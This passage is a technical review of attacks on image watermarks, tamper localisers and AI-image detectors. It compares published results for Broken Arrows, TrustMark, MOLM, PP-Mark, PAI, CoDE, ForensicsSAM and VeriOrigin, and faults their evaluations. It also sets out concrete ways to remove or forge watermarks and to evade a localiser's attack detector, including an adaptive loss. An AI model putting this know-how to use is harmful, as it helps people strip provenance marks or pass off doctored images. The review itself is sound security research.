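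Real decoders don't automatically satisfy the assumption about directions. Gesny and Giboulot corrected the learned decoders' outputs to remove correlations, but their 200 photographs are too few to confirm a rate of one in a million, so their comparison depends on the formula. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) reports that on unmarked pictures, the decoder of the InvisMark watermark matched about 41% of the expected bits, where coin flips would match 50%. Ko and Kim set its threshold for a 1% FPR at 49%, which would be far too low if the bits behaved like fair coin flips.

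### Public decoders and secret keys

Anyone who holds a learned decoder can compute the gradient of c and follow it. The message offers no protection because the decoder can extract it from any marked image. Gesny and Giboulot point out that these systems have no separate key, so publishing the decoder gives an attacker everything needed to erase or copy a mark.

Broken Arrows, which Teddy Furon and Patrick Bas published in 2008, has a public method and a secret key. It splits a picture into coarse and fine detail with a wavelet transform, keeps 60,492 of the resulting coefficients (in the version that Gesny and Giboulot ran), and combines them along 128 secret directions. The key also defines 50 cones in that 128-dimensional space. The embedder moves the picture into the nearest cone, as far from its surface as the permitted change allows, and the detector flags any picture inside a cone.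 Using 50 cones raises the FPR to at most 50 times that of a single cone, so the threshold has to allow for this.

An attacker who knows all this except the key can't compute the gradient. A random direction in 60,492 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/246 with the gradient, so a step in that direction has about 0.4% of the effect of a step of the same size by an attacker who knows the key.

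### Four attackers and three watermarks

Gesny and Giboulot compared Broken Arrows with two learned watermarks, Meta's Videoseal (256 bits) and TrustMark (100 bits). They marked 200 photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and scaled every watermark to a PSNR of 42 dB (a typical change of two intensity steps). They set the FPR at one in a million, and argue that guaranteeing this rate under every attack matters more than guaranteeing one in 10¹⁰⁰ under a few kinds of image processing.

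The white-box and black-box attacks search for the smallest change that pushes an image below the detection threshold, as FAB does for classifiers. The results give the share of watermarks removed at each PSNR, using the most successful attack in each scenario. A good watermark can be removed only at a low PSNR.

| The attacker has | Learned watermarks | Broken Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| The detector and its gradients, plus the key for Broken Arrows | Removal at around 60 dB | Complete removal only at around 40 dB |
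| Yes-or-no answers to 2,000 queries | Complete removal at a PSNR nearly 15 dB higher than for Broken Arrows | Much larger change needed |
| A stand-in for the detector, such as a model that judges image quality | TrustMark weakest at 28 dB and above; Videoseal strongest below 35 dB | Strongest at 35 dB and above |
| Nothing | Removal only at 30 dB or below; Videoseal slightly ahead, TrustMark last | Removal only at 30 dB or below |

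In the white-box scenario, the attack on the learned decoders took 250 steps, and a better search might still find smaller changes that defeat them. Broken Arrows faced a harsher test, because the attacker also had the secret key and used the mathematically optimal attack. Even so, defeating Broken Arrows required a change ten times as large (20 dB).

Embedding the watermark changed each image by 42 dB. Undoing that change always removes the mark, so no watermark of that strength can force a perfectly informed attacker to change the image much more. Broken Arrows comes close to this limit. Changes about an eighth as large as the marks themselves were enough to remove the learned watermarks. Gesny and Giboulot attribute this to "blind spots" that a network's finite training set leaves in its detection region and that gradients make easy to find.

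A change with a PSNR of 60 dB averages a quarter of an intensity step, slightly less than the error from rounding pixel values, so saving the image might erase some of these attacks. An attacker can reach the same PSNR using whole steps by changing one value in fifteen by one step. Saving the files first might lower the attacker's PSNR by a few decibels, but it would hardly close a 20 dB gap.

An attacker who sees only the detector's yes-or-no answers estimates the gradient by trying small changes near the decision boundary. The gap of nearly 15 dB surprised Gesny and Giboulot, because the attack they chose works best on nearly linear detectors and Broken Arrows is one. They found that the attack starts from a worse position against Broken Arrows, which slows its later progress. The gap may also arise because the search covered only the lowest 1.25% of spatial frequencies, while Broken Arrows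 puts part of its signal in the middle frequencies. Running the attack over a wider band would show how much of the gap comes from the watermark and how much from the choice of frequencies.

The watermarks rank differently when the attacker uses a stand-in model. One attack follows the gradients of a model that scores image quality, on the theory that watermarks look like slight damage. It worked best against TrustMark, less well against Videoseal and had no effect on Broken Arrows. The other attack redraws patches of the image with a generative model's compression network until the PSNR falls to a set level. It was more effective against Broken Arrows because the network discards the middle frequencies. Gesny and Giboulot suggest moving the watermark signal to the lowest frequencies, though this would cause visible artefacts.

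An attacker without any access uses ordinary processing or redraws the whole picture. Of the ordinary operations Gesny and Giboulot tried, only JPEG compression at quality 5 removed any watermarks, and that setting visibly ruins a photograph. They did not test cropping or rotation, which developers can handle separately, so their comparison provides little evidence about screenshots.

PSNR understates the threat from redrawing, and two other papers tested redrawing while allowing the large pixel changes it causes. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model to redraw watermarked images at 22 to 25 dB. Ownership checks succeeded on 0.28% of images with Stable Signature and 0.30% with EditGuard, a watermark made to reveal edits. In Ko and Kim's tests at an FPR of at most 1%, redrawing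 left TPRs of 0.01 to 0.06 for Stable Signature and HiDDeN, and 0.85 to 0.39 for TrustMark, depending on its strength.

Watermarks that the generator builds into its starting noise did much better. Gaussian Shading kept 99.98% in Liu and colleagues' test, and PP-Mark kept 0.98 in Ko and Kim's. An attacker with no access can still remove many pixel-level marks and leave the pictures usable. The last row of the table therefore overstates the robustness of all three watermarks.

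Gesny and Giboulot also drew a new key for every photograph. A company that reuses one key gives attackers more information, because averaging many marked pictures blurs out their content and leaves what they have in common.

### MOLM and an attack that left its budget unused

*MOLM* (Fares, Tastan et al., 2025) tests this averaging attack on its own watermark, Mixture of LoRA Markers, which adds four small sets of extra weights (LoRA adapters) to each of 14 layers in an image generator. In each layer, two bits of a 28-bit key choose which set is active, and a separate network, the extractor, reads the key back from the picture. After an attacker averaged up to 5,000 pictures and subtracted the result, the extractor still recovered at least 96% of the bits. Bit recovery for another watermark, WOUAF, fell to between 85% and 90%.

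Fares and colleagues then attacked the extractor with PGD. They call the attack black-box in their abstract, but in the experiment the attacker has the extractor's weights and the detection threshold. The budget limits the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per value on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested two extractors they had trained, one on clean pictures and one with augmentation (random distortions). The table gives the share of key bits recovered and the FID, which measures how far the statistics of a set of pictures are from those of real photographs (lower is closer).

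| MSE budget | PSNR | Typical change, in steps of 255 | Bits recovered, no augmentation | FID | Bits recovered, with augmentation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30 dB | 8 | 0.93 | 27.7 | 1.00 | 28.4 |
| 0.01 | 20 dB | 25 | 0.81 | 27.8 | 0.99 | 28.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 dB | 81 | 0.60 | 28.4 | 0.96 | 29.0 |

Fares and colleagues conclude that removing the mark requires visible damage. The figures can't support this, because an attacker with the largest budget, an MSE of 0.1, can erase the picture. If a photograph's values are spread evenly between black and white, turning it plain grey gives an MSE of 0.083. The extractor returns the same 28 bits for every plain grey picture, and on average half of them match a randomly chosen key. A competent attack must therefore bring the accuracy down to about 0.5 on such photographs. An attack that leaves it at 0.96 fails the second check in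 the earlier list, that an unlimited budget must succeed.

The likely reason is that the attack used only a small part of the change it was allowed. The FID rose by less than one point between the smallest and largest budgets, whereas changes of 81 steps per value would turn a picture into something like television static and raise the FID sharply.

The objective is also poorly chosen. If pᵢ is the extractor's probability that bit i is 1, the attack minimises

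(1/M) Σ (pᵢ − ½)²,

which pushes every probability towards one half. The extractor rounds, though. Moving a probability from 0.99 to 0.51 removes nearly all of that bit's loss, yet the bit still reads as 1. Tramèr and colleagues would call this loss inconsistent. An extractor that is extremely sure of its bits may also return gradients too small to use, and training with augmentation may well make it surer. The description of the attack gives neither the number of steps nor their size, so a reader can't tell whether the search had time to converge.

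Even the extractor without augmentation looks suspiciously strong. It kept 93% of its bits at an MSE of 0.001, which allows an ℓ2 change of about 28 at 512 by 512 pixels. Singhi and colleagues measured 0.0% for Stable Signature at 4/255, a smaller budget. The 0.96 and the 0.60 are both upper bounds, and both are probably loose.

Bit accuracy doesn't directly give a detection rate either. At a bit accuracy of 0.81, about 23 of the 28 bits match on average. That would meet the 20-bit threshold for detection, but not the 27-bit threshold that Fares and colleagues use to trace an image to one of 1,000 users. They state that the 20-bit threshold has a false positive rate of 1%, but under their own coin-flip model it is 1.8%. Getting below 1% would take a threshold of 21 bits, which has a rate of 0.6%.

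In another test, the attacker knew the whole design and trained a separate copy of the generator with a different random seed. The original extractor recovered only about half the bits from the copy's images, as expected by chance, so the copy didn't reproduce the watermark. However, an attacker who had the extractor wouldn't need to train a copy.

### White-box access without the key

Liu and colleagues build their watermark, PAI, into a diffusion generator, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Each user has a private key K of 16,384 random numbers, one for each number in the starting noise. The generator computes the noise as

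√(−2 ln S) · cos(2πΦ(K)),

where S is a random salt that depends on the time of generation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. During the first five of 50 steps, the generator also multiplies its current estimate of the finished picture by 1 + 0.1K, which nudges the content in a direction that depends on the key. They call this semantic deflection. To check a picture, the provider runs the generator backwards with the user's key and compares the noise it recovers with the noise that the formula predicts. A small difference means that the key is right.

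Ownership checks still worked in three adaptive tests. Changing the timestamp stored with the picture had no effect. An attacker with the generator's weights failed to find the key by gradient search. In the third test, the attacker also knew the statistical model that the provider uses to recognise attacked pictures, and changed each number in the picture's compressed representation by up to 0.09 to move the representation towards a chosen region of that model. Ownership accuracy stayed at 100%, and the provider still recognised between 96% and 100% of the attacks.

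The attacker in the third test never had the user's key. Liu and colleagues fixed a random candidate key and computed the gradients with it, so the attack optimised the image against a different detector from the one used to test it. This is a reasonable model of an outsider, since the provider keeps the keys. But because it is a transfer attack between keys, its result isn't comparable with the white-box row for Broken Arrows, where the attacker received the key. The test also used only one budget and 50 rounds of optimisation, so it doesn't show whether a longer search would have succeeded.

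The failed key search is also weak evidence. It started from a random key and ran for 40 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001. If each epoch was a single update by a common optimiser such as Adam, each number in the key could move by only about 0.004 over the whole search, while two random keys differ by about 1.1 per number. If each epoch included many updates, the failure would be stronger evidence.

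Liu and colleagues also argue in a proof that a wrong key always gives a larger error than the right one, even as the wrong key approaches it. The proof treats the two keys' starting noises as independent, which adds a constant gap of 2 to the wrong key's error. However, both noises come from the same formula and the same salt, so they become identical as the keys converge, and the gap shrinks to zero. Their measurements are consistent with this. Keys that differed from the right one by a mean squared distance of 0.18 passed the ownership check 15.27% of the time, falling to 0.45% at 0.29 and zero at 0.30. Two random keys are about 2 apart, so a random guess would almost certainly fail, but an attacker who gets close enough to the right key can sometimes pass without matching it exactly.

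Against attacks that don't target PAI, some other methods beat it on either removal or forgery, but none did well on both. Gaussian Shading averaged 99.93% accuracy under removal attacks but only 15.77% under forgery. Stable Signature averaged 43.95% under removal and 99.92% under forgery, while PAI averaged 99.00% and 96.33%. Liu and colleagues argue that a single score can't separate the two kinds of attack, since removal lowers it and forgery raises it, and they add a check on the direction of the error. They fit the ownership check partly on images that had gone through removal, so these accuracies may not hold for removal methods that weren't used in the fitting.

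### Forging a mark

Ko and Kim tested white-box forgery against six existing watermarks and their own. They perturbed unmarked images with 150 steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, with the FPR set at 1%. The table gives the share of forgeries that passed as watermarked, the average number of steps they needed to pass, and the average PSNR against the unmarked images.

| Watermark | Forgeries accepted | Steps needed | PSNR |
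|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark | 100% | 2.4 | 75.7 dB |
| InvisMark | 100% | 3.1 | 72.7 dB |
| Stable Signature | 100% | 5.4 | 65.9 dB |
| HiDDeN | 100% | 8.1 | 63.0 dB |
| RingID | 100% | 2.3 | 74.5 dB |
| WIND | 100% | 22.2 | 55.8 dB |
| PP-Mark, score only | 76% | 17.4 | 67.7 dB |
| PP-Mark, score and proof | 0% | – | – |

The TrustMark forgeries changed the images by an average of 0.04 intensity steps, far less than rounding does, so the table doesn't show that these forgeries would survive in a saved file. But the attacks were allowed to change each value by up to two steps, and changing every value by that much gives a PSNR of 42 dB. A forger therefore has plenty of room to make larger changes until the mark survives saving.

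The threshold also makes forgery easy here. At an FPR of 1%, TrustMark accepts a picture when at least 58 of its 100 bits match, and unmarked pictures already match on about 48, so a forger has to gain only about ten. At the one-in-a-million FPR that Gesny and Giboulot use, a picture would need about 74 matching bits, and the forger would have to gain about 26. A loose threshold makes removal harder, however, so testing both attacks at the same loose threshold makes a watermark look strong against removal and weak against forgery.

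PP-Mark sets the signs of a pattern at 1,000 positions in the generator's starting noise. A public code determines these signs, and the producer derives that code from a secret key and generation details such as the prompt. The score measures how well the noise recovered from a picture correlates with the pattern. Anyone with the public code can compute the score and its gradients.

The 76% is a lower bound on what a white-box forger can achieve. Ko and Kim report only one budget, and the average PSNR of 67.7 dB is far above the 42 dB that the budget allows. Unless that average leaves out the failures, the attack barely changed the pictures on which it failed. The gradient has to pass through many steps of the diffusion model, where it can easily vanish, as Athalye and colleagues found with other long computations. More restarts or a different step size might well raise PP-Mark's 76% to 100%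 too. The 76% is also hard to reconcile with Ko and Kim's summary of threats, which lists the score as protection against outsiders who lack the producer's key.

Forgers with less knowledge did worse. Ko and Kim tried a black-box method that copies the mark from a single marked picture onto another by matching the two inside a substitute generator. It succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts against Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, which also mark the starting noise. When they took marks from those two systems and submitted the forgeries to the other detectors, acceptance was usually between 1% and 5%, compared with 1% by chance, and PP-Mark's score accepted no more than 1%. These low rates are weak evidence about a forger who copies a mark from a PP-Mark picture, because the reference pictures carried other systems' marks, and the attack broke Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading by copying their own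 marks.

The stricter version of PP-Mark also requires a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing anything about the secret key, that the producer derived the public code from that key and applied the pattern correctly at a sample of positions. Without this proof, a dishonest signer could search for a code that happens to fit an unmarked picture. Ko and Kim simulated this search with 10,000 random codes per picture and always found one that passed the score threshold.

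The proof is also tied to a hash of the exact pixels, which explains the zero in the table. Any attack changes at least one pixel, so the old proof no longer matches. Honest recompression also invalidates the proof, as it does the hard binding in C2PA's manifests. Ko and Kim acknowledge that a plain signature on the image hash is a simpler way to do this when people trust the signer, and that their proof adds evidence that somebody embedded the watermark. Once a platform has re-encoded the upload, only the score can be checked, and three out of four forgeries passed that check in the white-box test.

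## Do tamper detectors still mark the edited region?

A tamper localiser has to show which part of a picture somebody changed. Undefended localisers lose nearly all their accuracy when a white-box attacker changes each pixel value by one to three intensity steps. Two defences from 2025 restore most of that accuracy, but only against attackers who don't account for the defence. Localisers that rely on a watermark do much better on ordinary pictures. A 2026 comparison of them covers compression, blur and noise but no gradient-based attacks.

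### How the two kinds of localiser work

A passive localiser works on images that were not prepared in advance. EXIF-SC, for example, uses a network trained to produce similar features for small patches from photographs with the same camera metadata, so a patch pasted in from another photograph should stand out. It measures how consistent each patch is with the others, groups the patches and produces a heatmap, to which an analyst applies a threshold to get a mask. CAT-Net instead models the traces of JPEG compression, and MVSS-Net looks for differences in noise and for artefacts along the edge of an edit.

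A proactive localiser embeds a semi-fragile mark beforehand, which survives harmless processing but breaks under an edit. *DeepForgeSeal* (2025) explains that a broken mark is itself the sign of tampering, so the checker doesn't need the original. Some of these marks are made for faces, such as FaceSigns, which hides 128 bits in the pixels. Others, such as WaterLo, disappear only in the edited region, so they also show where the edit is.

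*VeriOrigin* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two marks to each image. One network hides a robust 100-bit message that identifies the source, and a second adds a faint low-frequency pattern that is sensitive to tampering. If somebody repaints a face, the pattern disappears there but remains elsewhere, and a detector network turns the difference into a mask of the edited region. During training, the researchers edit marked images and then compress, blur or add noise to them, so the detector learns to ignore this damage.

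### What a mask can get wrong

Pixel-level F1 compares the mask with the true edit. If TP is the number of edited pixels that the mask marks, FP the number of untouched pixels that it marks and FN the number of edited pixels that it misses, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose someone edited 10,000 pixels of a picture. A mask that covers half the edit and nothing else has an F1 of 0.67, and so does a mask that covers the whole edit plus 10,000 untouched pixels. The first mask misses part of the forgery, while the second could discredit an authentic part of the picture by marking it as edited.

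A mask that marks the whole picture still has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of the picture that was edited. That is 0.18 in this example and 0.36 for an edit that covers 22%. F1 is also of little use for authentic photographs, because a picture without an edit has no true positives. In one comparison, for example, the localiser SAFIRE correctly classified 39.2% of the pictures in the NIST set as real or forged, which is exactly the share of forged pictures in the set. This suggests that SAFIRE flagged every picture.

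### Passive localisers under attack

Tests of passive localisers usually cover only benign processing. *Revisiting Image Manipulation Localization under Realistic Manipulation Scenarios* (2025) uses Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG compression, and reports mean F1 scores of 0.608, 0.522 and 0.593 for its own method. The best earlier method in that comparison scored 0.539, 0.434 and 0.524. *Learning and Comparing Local Traces for Weakly Supervised Image Manipulation Localization* (2026) runs the same three kinds of test.

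Robustness to ordinary image processing doesn't predict resistance to an attacker with gradients. The localiser IF-OSN was trained on simulated social media processing so that it would still work on pictures that platforms had re-encoded. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization*, attacked it with full access to its weights. On the 160 spliced pictures of the Columbia set, its F1 fell from 0.706 to 0.038 under the strongest of six attacks.

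The six attacks were FGSM, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, three iterative methods (BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM), a variant called PGN that also penalises steep gradients, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for a small change that empties the mask. The first five had ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255, while C&W ran for 50 to 250 steps with a penalty on the size of the change. Peng and colleagues tested four localisers on Columbia, CASIAv1 (920 forged pictures), IMD20 (2,010) and MISD (227). The table shows the average F1 of CoDE, the strongest of the four on unattacked pictures, as a percentage of its F1 without an attack. The right-hand column shows the results with a defence added.

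| Attack | CoDE alone | CoDE with noise suppression |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 24.3 | 99.7 |
| C&W | 8.9 | 94.9 |
| BIM | 3.3 | 95.9 |
| PGD | 3.5 | 94.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 2.6 | 96.9 |
| PGN | 4.2 | 95.0 |

These figures average over all the budgets, so they don't show how much worse the result is at 3/255 than at 1/255. CoDE lost almost all its ability to mark the edited region even though the largest budget, 3/255, is well under half the 8/255 that most fingerprint tests use.

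An attacker can also choose where the detector raises a false alarm. In *Adversarial mimicry attacks against image splicing forensics*, Boato, De Natale and colleagues (2024) pushed the features of each patch towards a chosen target. On the Columbia dataset, EXIF-SC's AUC for the true splice fell from 0.94 to 0.64, while its AUC for a decoy area rose from 0.34 to 0.98. The attack required access to the feature extractor, but no knowledge of the clustering or the threshold. The decoy didn't transfer to a second detector, Noiseprint, but attacking both in turn fooled both. Running two detectors therefore helps only if the attacker doesn't know about one of them.

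### Noise suppression

The defence in the table is a small network that runs before the localiser. It predicts a change meant to cancel any adversarial noise and adds that change to the picture. The localiser stays the same, so it does not need retraining.

Peng and colleagues found that their defence network worked better when trained to restore the features in the localiser's middle layers than when trained to restore pixel values. Under FGSM, CoDE recovered 91.1% of its F1 with feature training, but only 50.6% with pixel training. A second stage trained the network so that the localiser would draw the same mask on an attacked picture as on the original. This stage also included unattacked pictures, to limit the harm the defence does to them. All the attacked training pictures came from one collection, CASIAv2, and one attack, FGSM at 3/255.

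The defended results on attacked pictures look too good when compared with those on unattacked ones. With the suppression network in place, CoDE kept 94.8% of its F1 on unattacked pictures and between 94.7% and 99.7% on attacked ones, so the six attacks had almost no effect on the defended system. A tester should expect this when the attack targets a different system, and Peng and colleagues computed all their attacks on the localiser alone. They describe the setting as white-box, but the attacker in their tests doesn't know that the suppression network exists.

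An adaptive attack would be easy to set up. If S is the suppression network and V the localiser, the attacker follows the gradient of V(x + S(x)) instead of V(x). Both are ordinary neural networks, so the attacker can compute this gradient directly, without the workarounds needed for rounding or randomness. Under this attack, CoDE would keep at most the published 94.7%, and possibly far less.

Some results also suggest that the network learned something other than noise removal. With the defence in place, MVSS-Net's F1 was higher on CASIAv1 pictures attacked with FGSM (0.502) than on unattacked ones (0.446). FGSM computes its noise from the true mask, so the noise inside the edit can differ systematically from the noise outside it. A network trained on such pictures can learn to recover the mask from the noise, an effect known as label leaking, but a real forger has no reason to add noise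 that reveals the mask.

### ForensicsSAM

Several recent localisers build on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model from Meta that outlines objects in pictures. Developers keep most of SAM fixed and train small additions for forgery. This saves computation, but it also gives attackers a copy of most of the localiser. An attacker can search for the change that most distorts the output of SAM's encoder E,

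maximise d( E(x + δ), E(x) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where d is a measure of distance, and hope that the distorted features mislead whatever comes after the encoder. This is a transfer attack on the finished localiser.

In *ForensicsSAM*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran four attacks of this type at budgets of 8/255 and 12/255. They compared their own localiser with three existing SAM-based ones on ten test sets totalling about 18,000 forged pictures. The table gives the average F1 and the range over the four attacks.

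| Localiser | No attack | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSAM | 0.626 | 0.246–0.260 | 0.244–0.248 |
| SAFIRE | 0.572 | 0.353–0.390 | 0.316–0.372 |
| FakeShield | 0.587 | 0.261–0.284 | 0.260–0.274 |
| ForensicsSAM | 0.753 | 0.648–0.660 | 0.630–0.642 |

ForensicsSAM's average F1 fell by between 0.093 and 0.123 (the smaller loss is 0.093 in the paper's table but 0.095 in its text). The loss varied widely between datasets. The attacks made no difference on Columbia, but on Coverage, where forgers copied part of a picture and pasted it elsewhere in the same picture, they reduced F1 from 0.781 to as low as 0.484.

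The undefended localisers' scores need careful reading because Peng and colleagues use "permuted" F1, which scores both the mask and its inverse and keeps the better result. An empty mask therefore scores the same as one that marks everything. On CocoGlide, a set of AI-inpainted pictures, AutoSAM scored between 0.355 and 0.361 under all eight combinations of attack and budget, and FakeShield scored between 0.358 and 0.378. Two different models are unlikely to score so similarly unless both have stopped working, so about 0.36 is probably the score of a useless mask on this set. The average for a useless mask over the ten sets seems to be about 0.245.

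Under attack, ForensicsSAM keeps about 76% to 82% of its advantage over a useless mask, which scores 0.245. The claimed 84% to 87% is higher because it is measured from zero. AutoSAM and FakeShield keep almost none of their advantage.

ForensicsSAM adds three parts to SAM. The "forgery experts" are small sets of extra weights that detect traces of editing and are always on. An attack detector, built from the public image classifier ResNet-18, scores from 0 to 1 how likely each picture is to contain adversarial noise. If the score exceeds 0.5, the model switches on its "adversary experts", extra weights that push the distorted features back towards those of the unattacked picture. Adding the adversary experts raised F1 on attacked pictures from 0.246 to 0.660.

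Peng and colleagues prepared ForensicsSAM's attacked training pictures in advance, using one attack on SAM's encoder, so its training never included noise computed against its own weights. ARIA's image comparator, which has access to the original picture, did train on noise computed against its own weights.

### Did any attack target the attack detector?

The attack detector's average accuracy was 0.998 on clean pictures and at least 0.998 under all four attacks at both budgets. The whole defence depends on this detector's decision. If an attacker keeps the detector's score below 0.5, the adversary experts stay switched off and the model's F1 under attack is 0.246.

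In one experiment, Peng and colleagues tried to attack the detector. They computed noise against the public model they had built the detector from, then added it to clean pictures and to pictures that already carried an attack on SAM. The detector labelled 99.9% of each group as attacked, with an F1 of 0.672 for the first group and 0.649 for the second.

The experiment gives little assurance. The noise came from the public starting model, and the later training had changed that model a great deal. The attack also didn't steer the picture towards the verdict "clean". It added more adversarial noise to pictures in which the detector was looking for adversarial noise, so the high accuracy is what one would expect. An attack on the trained detector would minimise something like

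Σ σ( β(sⱼ − ½) ) + λ · max(0, S − ½),

where sⱼ is the localiser's score for edited pixel j, S is the detector's score, σ is the smooth step from the earlier section on adapting attacks, and β and λ are constants. The second term disappears as soon as the picture passes as clean, and the attacker can spend the rest of the budget on hiding the edit. Tramèr and colleagues broke similar combinations of a model and an attack detector by working on both at once.

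The noise levels tested also favour the detector. It was trained on noise of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, but the tests used only 8/255 and 12/255. Larger changes are easier to spot, and Peng and colleagues suggest this is why the detector did slightly better at 12/255. The white-box attacks on CoDE worked at 3/255 or less, so a forger who had the weights of ForensicsSAM would probably start with noise that small.

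ForensicsSAM also classifies whole pictures as real or forged, with an accuracy of 0.817 on unattacked pictures and 1.000 on attacked ones. As with DinoHash's companion detector, accuracy that rises under attack can't measure robustness. The attacked group may have contained only forged pictures, or the model may treat adversarial noise as a sign of forgery, in which case anyone could make an authentic photograph look forged by adding noise. Testing attacked authentic pictures and reporting the results separately would settle the question.

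### What proactive localisers have faced

Chen and colleagues compared their own system with two older proactive localisers, EditGuard and GenPTW, and with several passive ones, including PSCC-Net. The table gives F1 on 100 pictures from TGIF2, a dataset in which recent image generators repainted part of each picture.

| Processing after the edit | VeriOrigin | GenPTW | EditGuard | PSCC-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
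| None | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.408 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 0.960 | 0.855 | 0.360 | 0.260 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.869 | 0.618 | 0.360 | 0.089 |
| Strongest blur | 0.866 | 0.892 | 0.360 | 0.357 |
| Strongest noise | 0.854 | 0.802 | 0.364 | 0.134 |

Preparing the pictures in advance gives a clear advantage. However, the comparison somewhat favours VeriOrigin, because its detector was trained on other pictures from the same collections, edited with the same tools.

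EditGuard's F1 was 0.360 under all three levels of JPEG compression and all three levels of blur, and the overlap between its mask and the true edit was 0.220 each time. A mask that marks the whole picture would give exactly these figures if the edits covered 22% of the picture on average. EditGuard therefore seems to have marked every pixel after even light compression. The cause may be a threshold that suits only uncompressed files, and choosing the threshold on compressed pictures might make the mask useful again.

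EditGuard's low scores in this comparison may also come from a fault in the test. After the researchers halved the images' size, its decoder recovered only 17.7% of the message bits, although guessing would recover about half. A decoder can't do that badly by chance, so either resizing systematically flips its output or something went wrong in the setup. The scores need to be confirmed by someone who isn't promoting a rival system.

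VeriOrigin also has a weak spot. Its F1 fell from 0.981 at a blur width of 1.2 pixels to 0.866 at 1.25 pixels. This sudden drop suggests its tolerance ends near the strongest processing used in its training. An attacker could find that limit without gradients by trying a few blur settings.

All ten conditions in this localisation test are either unprocessed pictures or pictures with ordinary compression, blur or noise. The main experiments include no gradient-based attack on the detector network. OmniGuard, a successor to EditGuard, adds simulated AI edits to its training to make localisation more robust, and DeepForgeSeal trains its mark by adversarial reinforcement learning. Such training may help, but measuring robustness to an attacker who follows the detector's gradients requires attacking the finished detector.

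Liu and colleagues come closer to such a test with PAI, the watermark that steers a diffusion generator with a private key. PAI locates edits by running the generator backwards and looking for areas where the recovered starting noise differs most from the expected noise. Its localisation AUC was 0.898, and the researchers report that it still worked when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had re-rendered the whole picture, a change that defeats pixel-level methods such as EditGuard. However, the white-box tests in the previous section measured only whether PAI still recognised the owner and the attack, not whether an attacker could move the area that PAI marks as edited.

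### A mark that has to survive and break

A semi-fragile watermark must survive compression but break where the image is edited. An attacker can restore the watermark's pattern inside an edited area to hide the edit, or break the pattern in an untouched area to make the detector falsely flag it as edited.

A simple model shows why a designer can't fully protect both halves. Suppose the embedder divides the picture into blocks of 64 pixels and moves each pixel value up or down by four steps, following a list of signs. The detector removes as much of the picture's content as it can, multiplies what is left by the same signs and averages the result over each block. An intact block gives 4, which compression reduces to 2 in this example. An edited block gives about 0 because the new pixels don't follow the signs. The detector marks a block as edited if its average is below 1.

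An attacker who knows the signs can hide an edited block by changing each pixel one step in the matching direction, which raises the block from 0 to 1. The same change in the opposite direction lowers a compressed but unedited block to 1, and slightly more makes it look edited. If the designer raises the threshold to 1.5, hiding an edit takes 1.5 steps per pixel, but making an unedited block look edited takes only about 0.5. The two amounts always add up to 2, the strength of the mark after compression, so the designer can raise both only by embedding a stronger mark, which people are more likely to see.

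An attacker who doesn't know the signs does much worse, because random changes of four steps per pixel mostly cancel out and usually shift the average by only about half a step. Keeping the pattern secret therefore matters more than the exact threshold. VeriOrigin's detector takes only the picture as input, without a key, so anyone who has the network can compute which changes would alter the mask.

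An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change a picture by more than the real watermarks do. VeriOrigin's marked pictures have a PSNR of 32.1 dB, or a typical change of 6.3 steps per pixel value. GenPTW changes the picture by about as much, and EditGuard by about 4.2 steps. In the previous section, attackers removed learned watermarks with changes about an eighth as large as the mark. A localising pattern that a neural network reads may be similarly vulnerable.

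An attacker who can run the embedder can edit the picture and then mark it again without using gradients, which puts an intact pattern over the forgery. Only a secret key, or an embedder that stays on the owner's server, prevents this.

The robust message makes a hidden edit more harmful. On TGIF2, VeriOrigin's decoder recovered all the message bits from edited pictures, as its designers intended. If an attacker can also suppress the localising pattern, the checker sees a valid source and an empty mask on a doctored picture. *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication* (2026) describes the general problem that a robust mark may stay readable after the picture's content is changed, and so authenticate content that its owner never made.

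One response is to tie the mark to the picture's content. SEAL derives its watermark pattern from features of a caption, so a picture with new content should no longer fit its mark. These methods depend on a network's description of the picture, though, and attackers have manipulated such descriptions and bypassed SEAL's check. Another response is to use a shared secret key to authenticate the data needed to rebuild the original, so that an investigator can recover the original and compare the two pictures. Forging that data would require breaking standard cryptography, but recovery works only if the data survives in the file. VeriOrigin can also restore the original exactly, provided nobody has compressed or altered the file since it was marked.

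## Do detectors of AI-generated images hold when the attack was built on another detector?

If nobody marked, fingerprinted or signed a generated image, a detector can only examine its pixels. Commercial services such as HIVE and Sightengine keep their detectors' weights secret, so the realistic test for them is a transfer attack, which is built on a public detector. Most detectors tested this way do badly when the attack is built on several public detectors, or on one similar in design to the target.

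Carlini and Farid showed this weakness in 2020. They reduced a forensic classifier's AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005 with white-box access, and to 0.22 with an attack built on a substitute classifier. AUC here is the probability that the classifier scores a generated image higher than a real one.

### Kinds of detector

Most detectors are trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on photographs and the output of one early generator. Corvi and colleagues changed the network's first layer so that it doesn't shrink the picture and lose fine detail. UnivFD, by Ojha and colleagues, instead uses the public image-and-text network CLIP unchanged and trains only a single linear layer on the 768 numbers that CLIP returns for a picture. This helps it recognise pictures from generators it never saw in training, but it means that an attacker can download nearly all of the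 detector.

Reconstruction-based detectors need no training. Many image generators work on compressed images and use an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image and a decoder expands it again. The autoencoder can usually reproduce an image closely if its decoder produced that image, while a photograph changes more. AEROBLADE measures this change with LPIPS and treats a small change as a sign that the image is generated.

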